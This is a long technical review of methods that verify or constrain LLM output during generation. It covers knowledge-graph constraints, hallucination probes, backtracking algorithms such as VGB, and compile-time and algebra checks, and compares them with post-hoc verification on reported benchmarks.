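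The paper's accuracy figures, 72% without the method and 89% with it, come from a constructed example, and no model actually answered the 1,000 questions. Another worked example gives a speed of 553 million tokens per second, which is inconsistent with 7.7 seconds for 128 tokens, or about 17 tokens per second.

### Following the paths of a knowledge graph

Token blocking is more practical when the generator only has to write facts in a fixed format. A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triple made up of two things and the relation between them, such as "Ingrid Solvane → born in → Bergen". *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested a method that restricts a generator to chains of triples that exist in the graph.

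The system collects all chains of up to two triples that start from a person or thing named in the question. It converts them to text and stores them in a prefix tree, which records the tokens that can follow each partial chain. While the generator writes a chain, the system gives every token the tree doesn't allow a probability of zero. After "Ingrid Solvane → born in →", for example, the generator could write only "Bergen", so the tree supplies the fact as well as checking it.

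The generator, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, writes ten chains in parallel and proposes an answer after each. A general model such as ChatGPT then reads the chains and proposals and writes the final answer without any constraint.

One test question asked for the wife of the historian Niall Ferguson. Without the constraint, the generator invented a chain through a child called Mabel Rose Ferguson and arrived at the wrong woman. With the constraint, the chain went through Ferguson's son Thomas to the boy's other parent, Ayaan Hirsi Ali, the right answer.

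Luo's group tested its system on two sets of questions that the knowledge graph Freebase can answer. On the easier set, WebQSP, the system gave at least one correct answer to 92.6% of questions, compared with 59.3% for ChatGPT alone. On the harder set, CWQ, the figures were 72.7% and 34.7%. The system took 3.6 seconds on average to answer a WebQSP question. A method that retrieves chains and passes them to a model took 2.6 seconds and was right on 85.7%. Another method, in which a model explores the graph step by step, took 16.1 seconds and was right on 75.1%.

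Only part of this gain comes from the constraint. When the researchers removed it, accuracy fell significantly on WebQSP but hardly changed on CWQ. However, only 48.1% of the correct answers on CWQ then came with a reasoning chain that exists in the graph, whereas the constraint guarantees that all of them do. In one case where the chain was not in the graph, the generator correctly answered that the American football player JaMarcus Russell is from Mobile, although its chain gave Tampa as his birthplace.

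A chain can also be true but irrelevant. When Luo's group removed the general model that sorts through the constrained generator's proposed answers, the share of answers that were correct fell from 80% to 58% on WebQSP and from 61% to 33% on CWQ. The generator also has to learn which chains are useful. With the same constraint but no fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B led to a correct answer on only 28% of WebQSP questions, about half as many as ChatGPT answered correctly without a graph.

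*Decoding on Graphs* (2024) applies a similar rule to individual reasoning steps. After the film title "Blue Hawaii", for instance, the generator can continue only with the relation for the film's actors or the one for its filming locations. The intermediate analysis and the conclusion are unconstrained, and so is the final answer in the method that Luo and colleagues tested, so the text the user reads draws on the graph but is not checked against it.

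### Warning signs inside the generator

Other methods use the generator's hidden states, rather than an outside source, while it writes. Hidden states are the lists of numbers that the model's layers compute for every token, and the model derives the next token's probabilities from them. They contain more information than the chosen token does. Interpretability researchers have found patterns in them that correspond to whether a model recognizes a name, and these patterns influence whether it answers a question or declines.

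A probe is a small classifier trained to detect such patterns. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. They chose these because each occupies a definite stretch of tokens, whereas a claim may not be clear until the end of the sentence.

The simplest version multiplies each number in the hidden state *h* by a learned weight, adds the results, and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1:

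risk = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where *w* contains the weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is the function that does the conversion. The generator has already computed *h*, so the probe adds almost no work. A name's score is the highest score of any of its tokens. In "born in 2002", for example, only the last digits may be wrong.

Training the probe is the expensive part. The researchers had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for the names and dates in thousands of long answers and label each as supported or not. They counted details labeled "insufficient information" as invented, so the probe may partly learn to recognize obscure facts. The labels also contain errors. In a test with planted mistakes, the labeling system caught 80.6% of them but flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details.

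On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the probe ranked a random invented detail as riskier than a random supported one 87% of the time. A version that also adds small trainable parts to the generator did so 90% of the time, and semantic entropy 71%. At a threshold that flagged 10% of supported details, the simple probe caught 65% of invented ones and the extended version caught 72%.

These rates are too low for a system that stops at the first flag. If the flags are independent, it would abandon 88% of error-free biographies with 20 names and dates, the same share as the strict rule with a verifier that rejects 10% of true claims.

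Obeso and colleagues tested stopping only on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Without monitoring, Llama 3.3 70B answered about 80% of the questions, and fewer than 30% of those answers were right. When the system replaced flagged answers with "I don't know", accuracy on the remaining questions rose. But reducing errors meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers, which the researchers consider impractical for ordinary use.

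The probes are worst at detecting false connections between real things. "Solvane studied at the University of Bergen" contains no invented name, but it would be false if she had studied only in Oslo. The labeling system sometimes marked the whole phrase in such cases, so the probes learned to catch some of them. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the weighted sum with a small neural network, which can recognize more complex patterns, and reports better detection than with simple probes. Like the simple probes, it focuses on names and similar details, because a claim often takes a complete sentence to express.

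A probe also works on text that another model wrote. When one model read another's answers, its probe usually did only two to four percentage points worse than a probe on the model that wrote them. A company could therefore monitor a generator whose hidden states it can't access by having an open model read the output, though running a second model takes more computation than probing the generator itself. The result also suggests that the probes rely mainly on signals that different models share, and less on what only the generator has learned.

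### Erasing the last ten tokens

Flagging a likely error is more useful if the system can repair the text without abandoning it. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DSVD*, use probes to trigger backtracking. They first tested whether errors are easier to detect before or after the model writes them, using one probe on the hidden states for the question and another on those for the answer. On science questions, the question probe ranked a wrong answer as riskier than a right one 65% of the time, compared with 87% for the answer probe. On trivia, the figures were 68% and 76%.

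Training the probes required knowing where each wrong answer went wrong. In one example, the model was asked which company made the Toyopet Master and named Suzuki instead of Toyota. For every position in the wrong answer, the method calculates how probable the right answer would have been if the model had started writing it there. It labels the position where this probability is highest as the point of error.

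During generation, the system then works as follows:

1. The probes score each token as the generator writes it.
2. If any of the last ten tokens has a risk above 50%, the system erases all ten.
3. It searches for five probable continuations of 20 tokens each.
4. It keeps the one with the best combination of high probability and low risk, then continues normally.

The system goes back ten tokens because the probes tend to react slightly late. A single token may also be too little to judge. For example, "New" in "located in New Zealand" could still lead to a correct answer. The third step needs a search because the generator otherwise always takes the most probable token and would write the same ten tokens again.

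Guo and colleagues measured an added delay of about 5% when the system never went back to make a correction, 10% with five corrections and 20% with ten. Self-Refine took more than five times as long as plain generation.

The benefits were usually small. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of true answers rose from 37% to 56% for Llama 2 7B. It rose only from 62% to 65% for Llama 3 8B, and it fell slightly for Qwen2.5 7B. Factual precision in biographies rose by 0.7 points for Llama 2, 1.8 for Llama 3 and 2.5 for Qwen.

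Some corrections only replace one fabrication with another. When asked about Joaquín Eufrasio Guzmán, Llama 3 began to describe a Mexican-American artist. After backtracking, it described a Mexican politician who governed Sinaloa from 2011 to 2017. Guzmán was a president of El Salvador in the 1840s, but the paper lists this as a success because the answer key requires only "politician". The probes detected a real error that the generator didn't have the facts to correct.

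### Penalizing a token before it is chosen

In *Look Before You Leap*, Ryu and colleagues present a method that intervenes before a risky token enters the text. The method measures how much each possible next token depends on a block of layers associated with recalling facts. To find this block, they switched off part of the processing in several layers at a time and recorded how far the probability of correct answers fell. It fell most at layers 12 to 18 in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and at layers 20 to 26 in Mistral 7B.

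For a candidate token *v*, the signal is

δ(*v*) = log *p*(*v*) − log *p*₀(*v*),

where *p* is the token's normal probability and *p*₀ its probability with the block switched off. A δ of 3 means that the block makes the token about 20 times as probable. The signal is close to zero for words like "the" and higher for names and numbers. False tokens produce extreme values more often than true ones do. A moderate value is therefore a sign that the generator is recalling a fact, while a very high one is a warning.

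The system adjusts each candidate's score accordingly:

score = log *p*(*v*) − 0.5 × max(0, δ − 3) + 0.3 if δ is between 0.5 and 3.

One of the paper's example questions is which Northern European country has had the best results in the PISA school tests since 2015. The unmodified model answers Finland, but the correct answer is Estonia. Suppose "Finland" has a probability of 50% and a δ of 6, while "Estonia" has a probability of 20% and a δ of 2. The penalty reduces Finland's weight to 11% and the bonus raises Estonia's to 27%, which puts Estonia ahead. The system also keeps the five best partial texts at each step, so an early choice isn't final.

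Calculating δ exactly would require running the model twice per token, so the researchers trained a probe to estimate it from a single run. The probe placed 70% of the truly high-risk tokens in the high-risk range. Generation took only 10% longer per token than plain decoding, partly because the system stops its search early. Without early stopping, the time per token roughly doubled.

The strongest result was for biographies by Llama 3.1 8B, where factual precision rose from 47.1% to 67.2%. The same method added only 0.9 points for Mistral and 0.1 for Qwen. Even for Llama, the signal may explain only a small part of the gain. In a trial on 100 biographies, turning on both the penalty and the bonus raised precision from 57.8% to 61.6%. Other parts of the method, or the choice of biographies, may account for much of the rest.

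On TruthfulQA, the combined score for true and informative answers improved for all three models. Llama's score rose because more of its answers were informative (78%, up from 70%), while the share of true answers fell slightly, from 62.9% to 62.0%.

Ryu's group notes that the method can penalize correct tokens and doesn't distinguish a fact the model failed to recall from one it never learned. They recommend it only for factual questions. The method also evaluates tokens one at a time, so it can miss a contradiction between statements that each look plausible.

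*Token-Guard* also uses the model's internal signals, but it scores short fragments as well as tokens. It discards high-risk fragments and generates replacements.

### Which errors can each method catch?

The table compares the three kinds of check on possible errors in a biography of Ingrid Solvane. The entries for the graph apply only to the parts of the text that the system constrains.

| Problem | Search after each sentence | Knowledge-graph constraint | Internal signal |
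|---|---|---|---|
| The generator guesses a date | Caught if a source gives the date | Blocked | Often caught |
| A real university, but not the one she attended | Caught if a source covers her studies | Blocked | Often missed |
| A falsehood the generator has learned well | Caught if the source is right | Blocked if the graph is right | Probably missed |
| An error that is also in the source | Missed | Written as fact | Caught only if it looks risky to the probe |
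| A true fact that is missing from the source | Marked as unsupported | Blocked | Usually unaffected |

Internal signals add little time but can't supply a fact that the generator lacks. Kang's and Guo's groups both tested biographies by Llama 2 7B, although they graded them somewhat differently. Backtracking with internal probes raised factual precision from 32.6% to 33.3% and added at most about 20% to the time. EVER, which checks every sentence against search results, raised it from 36.8% to 76.9% but took minutes per biography. If Solvane's date is wrong, a probe may flag "1958" as soon as it appears. The system still needs a source such as the obituary to find the correct date, 1963, and it needs most of the sentence to know what to search for.

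The two approaches could work together, with the probe selecting which details the system looks up. Guo's group suggests connecting its method to an outside knowledge base, and the second algorithm in *Truth-Aware Decoding* retrieves evidence when the safe mass is low. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 names and dates, 100 of them wrong, and a probe flags 70% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. The system then looks up 160 details instead of 1,000, or 84% fewer. But it doesn't look up 30 of the wrong ones, so even a perfect fact checker would leave them in the text.

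## What goes wrong when an imperfect verifier steers the text?

A verifier that guides generation can make the result worse than having no verifier. It scores the text at every step, so a small bias can affect the text many times, and each wrong score changes the text that later scores apply to. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, worked out how such errors grow and designed an algorithm that limits them by sometimes erasing text. Their experiments use strings of letters, digits and brackets, plus two small tasks with pretrained language models, and none involves checking facts.

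### What an exact score would achieve

The value of a prefix is the average final score the generator would get if it continued from there many times. If a biography scores 1 when it has no errors and 0 otherwise, the value is the chance that the finished biography has no errors.

Suppose the generator is starting the second half of Ingrid Solvane's biography. It turns to her maps 60% of the time and then finishes without an error in 80% of cases. The other 40% of the time, it turns to her family, which it has less information about, and finishes without an error in 20% of cases. Exact guidance multiplies each option's probability by its value, which gives 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 for the maps and 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 for the family. Choosing in proportion to these weights means picking the maps 86% of the time.

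Writing many whole drafts and keeping only the error-free ones would give the same result. Of 100 drafts, 56 would be error-free, and 48 of those (86%) would be about the maps. If the system repeats the calculation with exact values at every step, every answer is error-free, and the answers appear in the same proportions as among the generator's error-free drafts, without any drafts being discarded.

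Nobody has exact values for ordinary text, because computing them would require scoring every possible continuation. The usual substitute is a model trained on many texts that the generator has completed and a final check has scored. The model learns to predict the score from the beginning of each text.

### A 10% bias, repeated

Rohatgi and colleagues use a three-letter example to show how errors in these predictions build up. The generator writes a, b and c with equal probability, and a string is acceptable if it contains no c. The chance of success is the same after an a as after a b, so with exact guidance the generator writes each half the time and never writes c.

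Suppose the verifier scores every prefix ending in the letter a 10% too high. The weights for a and b are then 1.1 and 1, so a appears with probability 1.1/2.1 = 0.524. In a string of 100 letters, the average number of a's rises from 50 to 52.4. That is about half a standard deviation, which would be hard to notice. In a string of 10,000 letters, the average rises from 5,000 to 5,238. That is almost five standard deviations, so hardly any string still has a normal number of a's. The bias grows in proportion to the length, while random variation grows only with its square root.

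For individual strings, the distortion is much larger than 10%. A string of 100 a's becomes 105 times as likely as it should be, and a string of 100 b's becomes 1/131 as likely as it should be. All the strings are still acceptable, so the bias only changes how often the system writes each one. Similarly, a verifier that slightly overrated sentences with exact dates might fill a long factual answer with dates.

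Errors don't build up if the verifier's scores are consistent, meaning that the score of each prefix equals the average score after one more token, weighted by the generator's probabilities. The biased verifier's scores aren't consistent, because they are 10% too high after an a and correct after a b, while the average score after one more letter is 5% too high in both cases. Training a verifier to score prefixes from examples doesn't guarantee consistent scores.

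### A verdict that arrives one step late

A delay in the verifier's scores can do more damage than a bias. In a second example from the same paper, the generator writes 0 and 1 with equal probability, and the final score favours strings with many 1s. Exact guidance would write a 1 about 73% of the time. The verifier's scores for unfinished strings are never wrong by more than a factor of 1.9, but it gives each prefix the correct score for the prefix one digit shorter. 0 and 1 therefore get the same score as candidates for the next digit, so the guidance has no effect and 1s still appear only half the time.

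Factual claims cause the same problem when the verifier can judge them only at the end of a sentence. After "She became a professor in 19", such a verifier would score "5" and "6" equally. By the time the score drops, the wrong year is already in the text. Using the low score to choose the next token can't change the year, so the system has to be able to go back and correct it.

### Adding and erasing at random

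Rohatgi's group built such a system, called VGB (value-guided backtracking). It is based on a method that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989 for drawing random solutions to counting problems. Botta and colleagues had to set by hand how much text to erase and how often, whereas VGB derives the chance of erasing from the verifier's scores:

1. The text starts empty.
2. The system gives the option of erasing the last token a weight equal to the score of the current prefix.
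3. It gives each possible next token a weight equal to the generator's probability for that token times the score of the prefix with the token added.
4. It chooses one of these moves at random, in proportion to the weights.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the text is complete.

In the delay example, the score for the latest digit arrives when VGB considers the next one. After a 0, the weights for adding another digit are low, so VGB erases the 0 about 65% of the time. After a 1, the weights are higher, and VGB erases the 1 only 41% of the time. The late score now has an effect because VGB erases 0s more often than 1s.

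Backtracking also corrects the bias in the three-letter example. The inflated score makes the system more likely to add an a, but it also increases the weight for erasing that a. VGB erases the last letter 51% of the time after an a and 49% after a b. In the long run, the two effects cancel in the finished strings, provided the verifier scores finished strings correctly.

This method takes many moves. With an exact verifier, the weights for adding each possible token add up to the score of the current prefix, which is also the weight for erasing. Half of all moves therefore erase text, even when nothing is wrong with it. A text of *H* tokens takes *H*² moves on average, or 10,000 for 100 tokens.

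VGB can also add and erase whole sentences, which reduces the number of moves. A 20-sentence answer would take about 400 moves, 210 to write sentences and 190 to erase them. In the earlier calculation for an answer of this length, rejecting whole drafts required writing 56 sentences at 95% accuracy and 165 at 90%. VGB would therefore be a poor choice for a short factual answer from a good generator. It is worthwhile when acceptable drafts are so rare that resampling is impractical. In the three-letter example, only about one 100-letter string in 400 million billion would be acceptable.

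### What the guarantee requires

The main guarantee for VGB holds if the scores of finished texts are exact and the score of every unfinished text is within a fixed factor of its true value. VGB then produces finished texts in almost exactly the right proportions, however long they are. Larger errors in the scores of unfinished texts make it slower but not less accurate. If those scores can be wrong by a factor of two, the paper's limit on the number of moves is 16 times as high as with exact scores.

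The guarantee applies to a version that makes a fixed number of moves and starts again if it ends on an unfinished text. To save time, the experiments stopped at the first finished text, which can bias the results.

If the scores of finished texts are also slightly wrong, backtracking doesn't remove those errors, but they don't grow with the text's length. When the scores are off by at most 10%, each text's probability is off by at most about 21%. Without backtracking, the same 10% bias made one 100-letter string 105 times too likely.

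VGB's guarantee assumes that the verifier's scores are off by at most a fixed factor. A fact verifier's errors don't fit this assumption well, because a false accept gives full marks to an answer that should get zero. VGB would then return false answers as often as resampling with the same final verifier, so the ceiling on resampling also applies to VGB. The guarantee also fails if the verifier gives a score of zero to a prefix that could still lead to a correct answer.

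A second guarantee doesn't require exact final scores, only a limit on the average error over the texts the system is supposed to produce. It is much weaker, ensuring only that most good answers keep a reasonable chance of appearing. The number of moves in the proof grows with the fifth power of the length, although Rohatgi and colleagues didn't try to reduce it.

High accuracy on ordinary test examples isn't enough for either guarantee. Suppose only one string of 40 binary digits is acceptable, and the verifier gives every prefix of up to 20 digits a score of zero. These scores are off by at most one in a million, because the true values are that small. But they don't help the system choose the first 20 digits, so it has to guess among about a million combinations. Likewise, a verifier that is very accurate on the generator's typical drafts can be useless for finding a rare correct one.

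Backtracking can also fail when the scores estimate the remaining work instead of the chance of success. In *Caterpillar of Thoughts*, Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari (2026) studied systems that can return to any earlier text and have an estimate of the steps left from each. With exact estimates, the best method never has to go back more than one step. But if the estimates can be off by a fixed percentage in the worst possible way, the number of steps can grow exponentially. In their proof, the errors make all branches near the start look equally good, so the system has to explore them without guidance.

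Real errors may be less harmful than these worst cases. Azarmehr and colleagues had GPT-4 propose and rate partial solutions to the Game of 24. Their system returned to earlier partial solutions at random, favouring the highest rated, so that it wouldn't get stuck on one overrated solution. It solved 81% of 100 fairly hard games with two attempts at each, while an established search method solved 74% and used about a quarter more tokens.

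### Results on toy tasks

Using trained verifiers, Rohatgi's group compared VGB with guided generation that can't backtrack. On the three-letter task, VGB's strings stayed closer to the correct proportions. The advantage grew with string length, although the longest strings had only ten letters.

Another toy task reproduced the delay in the verifier's judgment. The generator wrote blocks of four or five binary digits. The second-to-last digit determined whether a block was acceptable, but the result was easy to see only after the last digit. The verifiers learned to judge the last digit long before they could judge the second-to-last. At that stage, a verifier gives no guidance on the second-to-last digit, so without backtracking about half the blocks are unacceptable, and only about one in 1,000 ten-block strings is acceptable. After the earliest stages of training, VGB found acceptable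 strings faster in actual running time, and its lead grew with string length.

The most detailed comparison used bracket strings, as Botta and colleagues had. Rohatgi's group trained a small language model on mostly square brackets and had it complete a string that began with 16 round brackets. They trained the verifier on 10,000 completions of that same beginning, which makes the test easier than real use. The table shows results for 3,000 completions per method.

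| Method | Correct | Different correct answers | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Guidance without backtracking | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |
| Highest-scoring of eight candidates for each token | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |

Momentum cut the number of steps by 80% by making the system less likely to switch between adding and erasing. However, in a separate test of how closely the answers matched the correct proportions, the version with momentum did no better than guidance without backtracking.

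In the last row, a much simpler method was more accurate than VGB and took about a third of the steps. The simpler method produced only 18 different correct answers, but that would hardly matter for a factual question with one right answer. VGB is most useful when the answers also need to vary in the same way as the generator's own answers.

Resampling whole drafts was also competitive with VGB. On 12 beginnings for which the generator was right 1% to 10% of the time, resampling took an average of 604 steps to get a correct string, compared with 416 for VGB. Resampling also gets the proportions exactly right, whereas VGB still had some error, about a third less than guidance without backtracking.

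### Worse than no guidance

*VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (Jeon, Vuong and Tao, 2026) tested similar methods on diffusion models, which can fill in the positions of a text in any order. One model produced a valid Sudoku grid 92.9% of the time without a verifier. When a verifier guided each step but the system couldn't undo earlier steps, the rate fell to 86.9%.

That verifier checked only whether a partial grid already broke a rule. It did so without error, but it passed many partial grids that had no valid completion. A fact checker that looks for contradictions in the text so far has the same weakness, because it can't detect whether the generator has the information to finish the sentence correctly. Taking the best of 16 finished grids gave 99.3%, and backtracking with momentum gave 100%.

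Guidance without backtracking raised the success rate for designing proteins that contain a prescribed structure from 8.7% to 15.0%. But choosing the best of 16 finished proteins reached 73.7%, so the guided method missed most of the improvement possible with a final check. Backtracking with momentum reached 82.0%.

Ordinary VGB is also bad at correcting early mistakes, because it can erase only from the end. If the wrong date is in the second sentence of Solvane's biography and the text has reached the twentieth, VGB has to erase 19 sentences to correct it. Jeon and colleagues tested this by giving the methods finished bracket strings that contained errors. VGB repaired 25.6% of them within the allowed number of moves, and 80.9% with momentum. A version for diffusion models, which can change any position, repaired 99.4%.

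### Results with pretrained language models

To test VGB on code, Rohatgi and colleagues had Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, write test cases for a Python function. Their main comparison kept only valid test cases. The error in the distribution of list lengths was about a quarter smaller with VGB than with a method that doesn't backtrack, but the two methods did about equally well on the types of data in the lists and the number of different test cases.

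VGB produced valid test cases more often than guidance without backtracking when the verifier used the average of the generator's hidden states over all the tokens written so far. The advantage disappeared when the verifier used only the latest token's hidden state. The researchers suggest that this state mostly reflects recent tokens, which would make it hard for the verifier to detect an earlier mistake.

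In the only test on ordinary English, the same model had to write a one-sentence story without the letter "e". The verifier was a simple filter that blocked any token containing that letter. One result began, "Vicky is having a party and wants to buy two hamburgars." The filter had let the model start the word "hamburgers", then blocked the tokens it needed to spell the rest correctly.

### How a filter leads into improbable text

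The misspelling happened because the filter checks only whether the next token is allowed, not whether a good continuation exists. Suppose a generator starts a sentence with A or B equally often. The filter allows everything after B, but after A it allows only one token, which the generator would produce once in 10,000 times. Half the filtered sentences still start with A and must continue with that improbable token. If the generator ran unfiltered and the unacceptable sentences were discarded, only about one in 10,000 of the rest would start with A, so the filter makes such sentences 5,000 times too common. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) describes this as committing to a prefix even when its most probable continuations are errors.

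Correcting the proportions requires weighting each possible token by the generator's chance of eventually completing the text successfully, as *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) points out. This chance is the value of the prefix, so a token filter amounts to guidance with a very crude estimate of that value.

A low safe mass is an early sign that the filter is forcing the generator to produce text it would rarely write on its own. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) describes a model that would reply "The answer is 14" but has to start with a curly bracket to fit a data format. The model has to continue from an opening to which it gave very low probability, and its later choices can also get worse.

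Backtracking helps with this problem, but it is unclear how much. In the test that banned the letter "e", GPT-4o-mini generally rated VGB's sentences more coherent than those from the filter alone. Jeon and colleagues repeated the task with a small diffusion model and found almost no difference in average quality, which scored 5.86 with backtracking and 5.72 without. Filters can also get stuck. In one of Rohatgi's runs, the system needed 148,251 steps to write a 16-token sentence because almost every likely next token contained an "e".

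### True statements that a filter blocks

A filter based on a knowledge source also blocks true statements that are missing from the source, and a longer answer is more likely to contain one. If the source is missing 2% of the true facts about a subject, independently of one another, a true biography with 20 claims has a 67% chance of passing the filter, and one with 40 claims has a 45% chance.

The system may also write something false in place of the blocked truth. Suppose Solvane earned her doctorate in Uppsala, but the knowledge graph records only that she studied in Oslo. If asked where she earned her doctorate, a generator restricted to the graph could follow the only available chain and answer Oslo. The answer would be wrong even though every fact in the chain is true. Without the restriction, the generator might have written Uppsala.

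Alpay and Alakkad warn that a checker with a blind spot can also pass a text that contradicts the knowledge base.

A false reject during generation is harder to discover than one in post-hoc verification. After post-hoc verification, the rejected claim is still in the draft, so a person or a better verifier can check it again. When a filter blocks the claim's tokens, the claim never appears. Backtracking can't recover it, because the blocked tokens still have a weight of zero when the system returns to that point. Lowering the weight of unsupported tokens without setting it to zero would still allow true claims that the verifier wrongly rejects, but it would also let some false claims through.

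Filtering can still help despite these problems. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that, for a given line of reasoning, restricting the final answer to valid outputs generally improves it. The argument assumes that the generator always has at least one allowed token to choose. Restricting the reasoning can also help, but only if the constraint still allows suitable reasoning.

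## On an equal budget, which works better, and for which uses?

In-loop verification works better when a check is fast and exact, as some checks on computer code are. When the verifier is a trained model that makes mistakes, checking finished drafts often works at least as well. For long factual answers, nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two approaches with the same generator, verifier, evidence and budget, so the choice depends on indirect evidence and practical needs.

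The outcome also depends on what counts towards the budget. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) points out that a verifier can use more compute than the generator if it writes out its reasoning. A system that generates *N* answers and checks each one *M* times writes *N*(1 + *M*) long texts. With eight answers and four checks each, that makes 40 texts, 32 of which are checks.

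### Compiling a program before it is finished

Zhou, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiers in the Loop*, compared the two approaches on code translation. The small model Qwen3-4B translated 300 programs from C to Rust. It also converted 150 JavaScript programs to TypeScript, which mainly means declaring the type of data each variable holds. Their in-loop method, Decoding Time Verification (DTV), works as follows:

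1. The generator writes to the end of a statement, block or function.
2. The system puts the unfinished program into a form the compiler can read and runs the compiler on it.
3. If the program passes, the system keeps the text and the generator continues.
4. If it fails, the system erases the last statement, shows the generator the error message and lets it try again.
5. If the same error comes back, the system erases the surrounding block or function.

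When an attempt still fails, the generator is given the error messages and starts another. The post-hoc method also retries with the error messages, but it runs the compiler only on finished programs. Each method could write at most 16 tokens for each token of the original program, including text it later erased. The table shows the share of programs that passed the compiler and, for TypeScript, a check for missing type declarations.

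| Method | C to Rust | JavaScript to TypeScript |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no checks during writing | 16.3% | 4.7% |
| One attempt with DTV | 47.0% | 21.3% |
| Repeated attempts, checks on finished programs | 72.3% | 33.3% |
| Repeated attempts with DTV | 82.0% | 46.0% |

In C-to-Rust translation with repeated attempts, DTV wrote an average of 5.3 tokens per original token, and the post-hoc method wrote 7.2. On a subset of 200 C programs, drawing 32 independent drafts produced a program that compiled in 44.5% of cases, compared with 84.5% for DTV, and used more tokens than DTV did.

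This gain required repairing errors as well as detecting them early. The full DTV method keeps the part that has already passed and repairs the rest, which was also the main source of savings in the earlier calculation for a 20-sentence answer. In a test on 100 C programs, it reached 85%, compared with 70% for a version that abandoned each attempt at its first error and 74% for a version without error messages during writing.

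Early correction typically reduced later errors in TypeScript but not in Rust. Zhou's group looked at programs that DTV translated successfully and the unchecked generator did not, and counted the types of error that occurred under both methods. In TypeScript, DTV typically produced half as many, because one wrong type declaration causes an error everywhere the program uses that variable. In Rust, the typical program had as many errors with DTV as without it.

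Checking during generation can save tokens but still take longer than checking afterward. DTV took 0.79 times as long as the post-hoc method for Rust but 1.85 times as long for TypeScript, where the checks are slower. With the larger Qwen3-30B, these ratios fell to 0.57 and 1.26 because generation takes longer while the checks take the same time.

DTV can lose its advantage when the generator is good enough. With Gemma-4-E4B, a Google model, the post-hoc method reached 93.5% on C to Rust and overtook DTV once the limit rose above about seven tokens per original token. DTV still improved Qwen3-30B's results, from 92% to 97% on Rust and from 57% to 66% on TypeScript.

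A program that compiles may still do the wrong thing. Only 8.3% of the Rust translations made with DTV passed all the tests of their behaviour, compared with 9.3% for the post-hoc method, a difference that could be due to chance. The compiler's results were exact, but DTV improved only the property that the compiler checks. Similarly, a fact checker that compares each sentence with one obituary would improve only the text's agreement with that obituary.

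### Checking algebra in milliseconds

Checking equations can also take little compute. *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) describes a system that finds equations in a model's reasoning and calculates both sides with ordinary algebra software while the model keeps writing. If the two sides differ, the system erases everything after the equation and adds a note with the two values and an instruction to redo the step. It does this at most three times per problem.

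On 2,700 symbolic mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.0% for Qwen3-30B, from 45.2% to 48.2% for Gemma-4-12B and from 23.4% to 24.8% for Qwen3-4B. Each check took about 25 milliseconds, and answers became only 6–7% longer. Corrections erased an average of 1 to 16 tokens, depending on the model.

The experiment compared checked answers with unchecked ones and did not include a post-hoc method. The system interrupted 53% of Qwen3-30B's answers and generated 6% more text. If it had waited until the end and rewritten each of those answers once, it would have generated about 50% more text, by a rough estimate. The results don't show whether those rewrites would have been more or less accurate.

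The same figures show that rejecting a whole draft for one failed check can discard correct answers. Without corrections, Qwen3-30B got 38% of its answers wrong, but the checker would have flagged more than half of all its answers. At least 15 answers in 100 therefore contained a flagged equation and still reached the right result. In some, the model presumably corrected the error itself. In others, the checker may have been wrong, because it ignores special assumptions in the problem. The checker also can't detect that a model has misread the question or chosen a bad strategy. It flagged between 22% and 72% of the wrong answers, depending on the model.

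Most factual prose has no equivalent of a compiler or algebra software. VERISCORE takes about 4.5 seconds per claim, nearly 200 times as long as one of these algebra checks. The best fact verifiers also make mistakes, even when they have the right document.

### When the verifier is a trained model

Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* that post-hoc selection fails when the generator almost never writes a correct answer, because there is rarely a correct answer to select. They argue that step-by-step search fails when the verifier is unreliable, because every surviving draft may contain the same step that the verifier scored too highly.

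Their own method (VGSC) is designed to avoid both problems. The generator proposes a next step, and two models score it. One estimates whether the step is correct, and the other estimates how likely the text so far is to lead to the right answer. The system accepts the step at random, with a probability that rises with the scores. After five rejections, it picks one of the proposals, again favouring high scores. It writes five solutions this way and returns the most common answer. Because acceptance is random, one inflated score is less likely to send all five solutions in the same direction.

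Fadeeva's group tested the methods on two sets of mathematics problems and one set each of science, common-sense and logic questions. The generator had 1.5 billion parameters and the verifier had 7 billion. The verifier was trained on data from the MATH collection. Beam search, the step-by-step method in the table, generates several next steps for each partial solution and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

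| Method | Tokens per MATH problem | MATH | Common sense | Average of five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 587 | 70.6% | 35.1% | 47.9% |
| 25 answers, simple vote | 14,778 | 76.5% | 46.6% | 56.2% |
| 25 answers, vote weighted by verifier | 14,791 | 80.5% | 49.8% | 59.4% |
| Beam search, scored by step correctness | 19,837 | 77.4% | 31.1% | 46.0% |
| Beam search, scored by likely outcome | 12,337 | 80.1% | 49.9% | 58.7% |
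| VGSC | 15,179 | 81.1% | 54.5% | 63.1% |

Beam search guided by step scores did worse on average than a single unchecked answer, although it generated over 30 times as much text on MATH. It improved results on MATH, the verifier's own domain, but worsened them on common-sense questions. Scoring the likely outcome worked better, probably because a correct step doesn't always bring the solution closer.

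VGSC's 3.7-point lead over the weighted vote is not due to the timing of verification alone, because VGSC used both the outcome predictor and the step verifier, while the vote used only the step verifier. VGSC also needed about 15% more computation on MATH.

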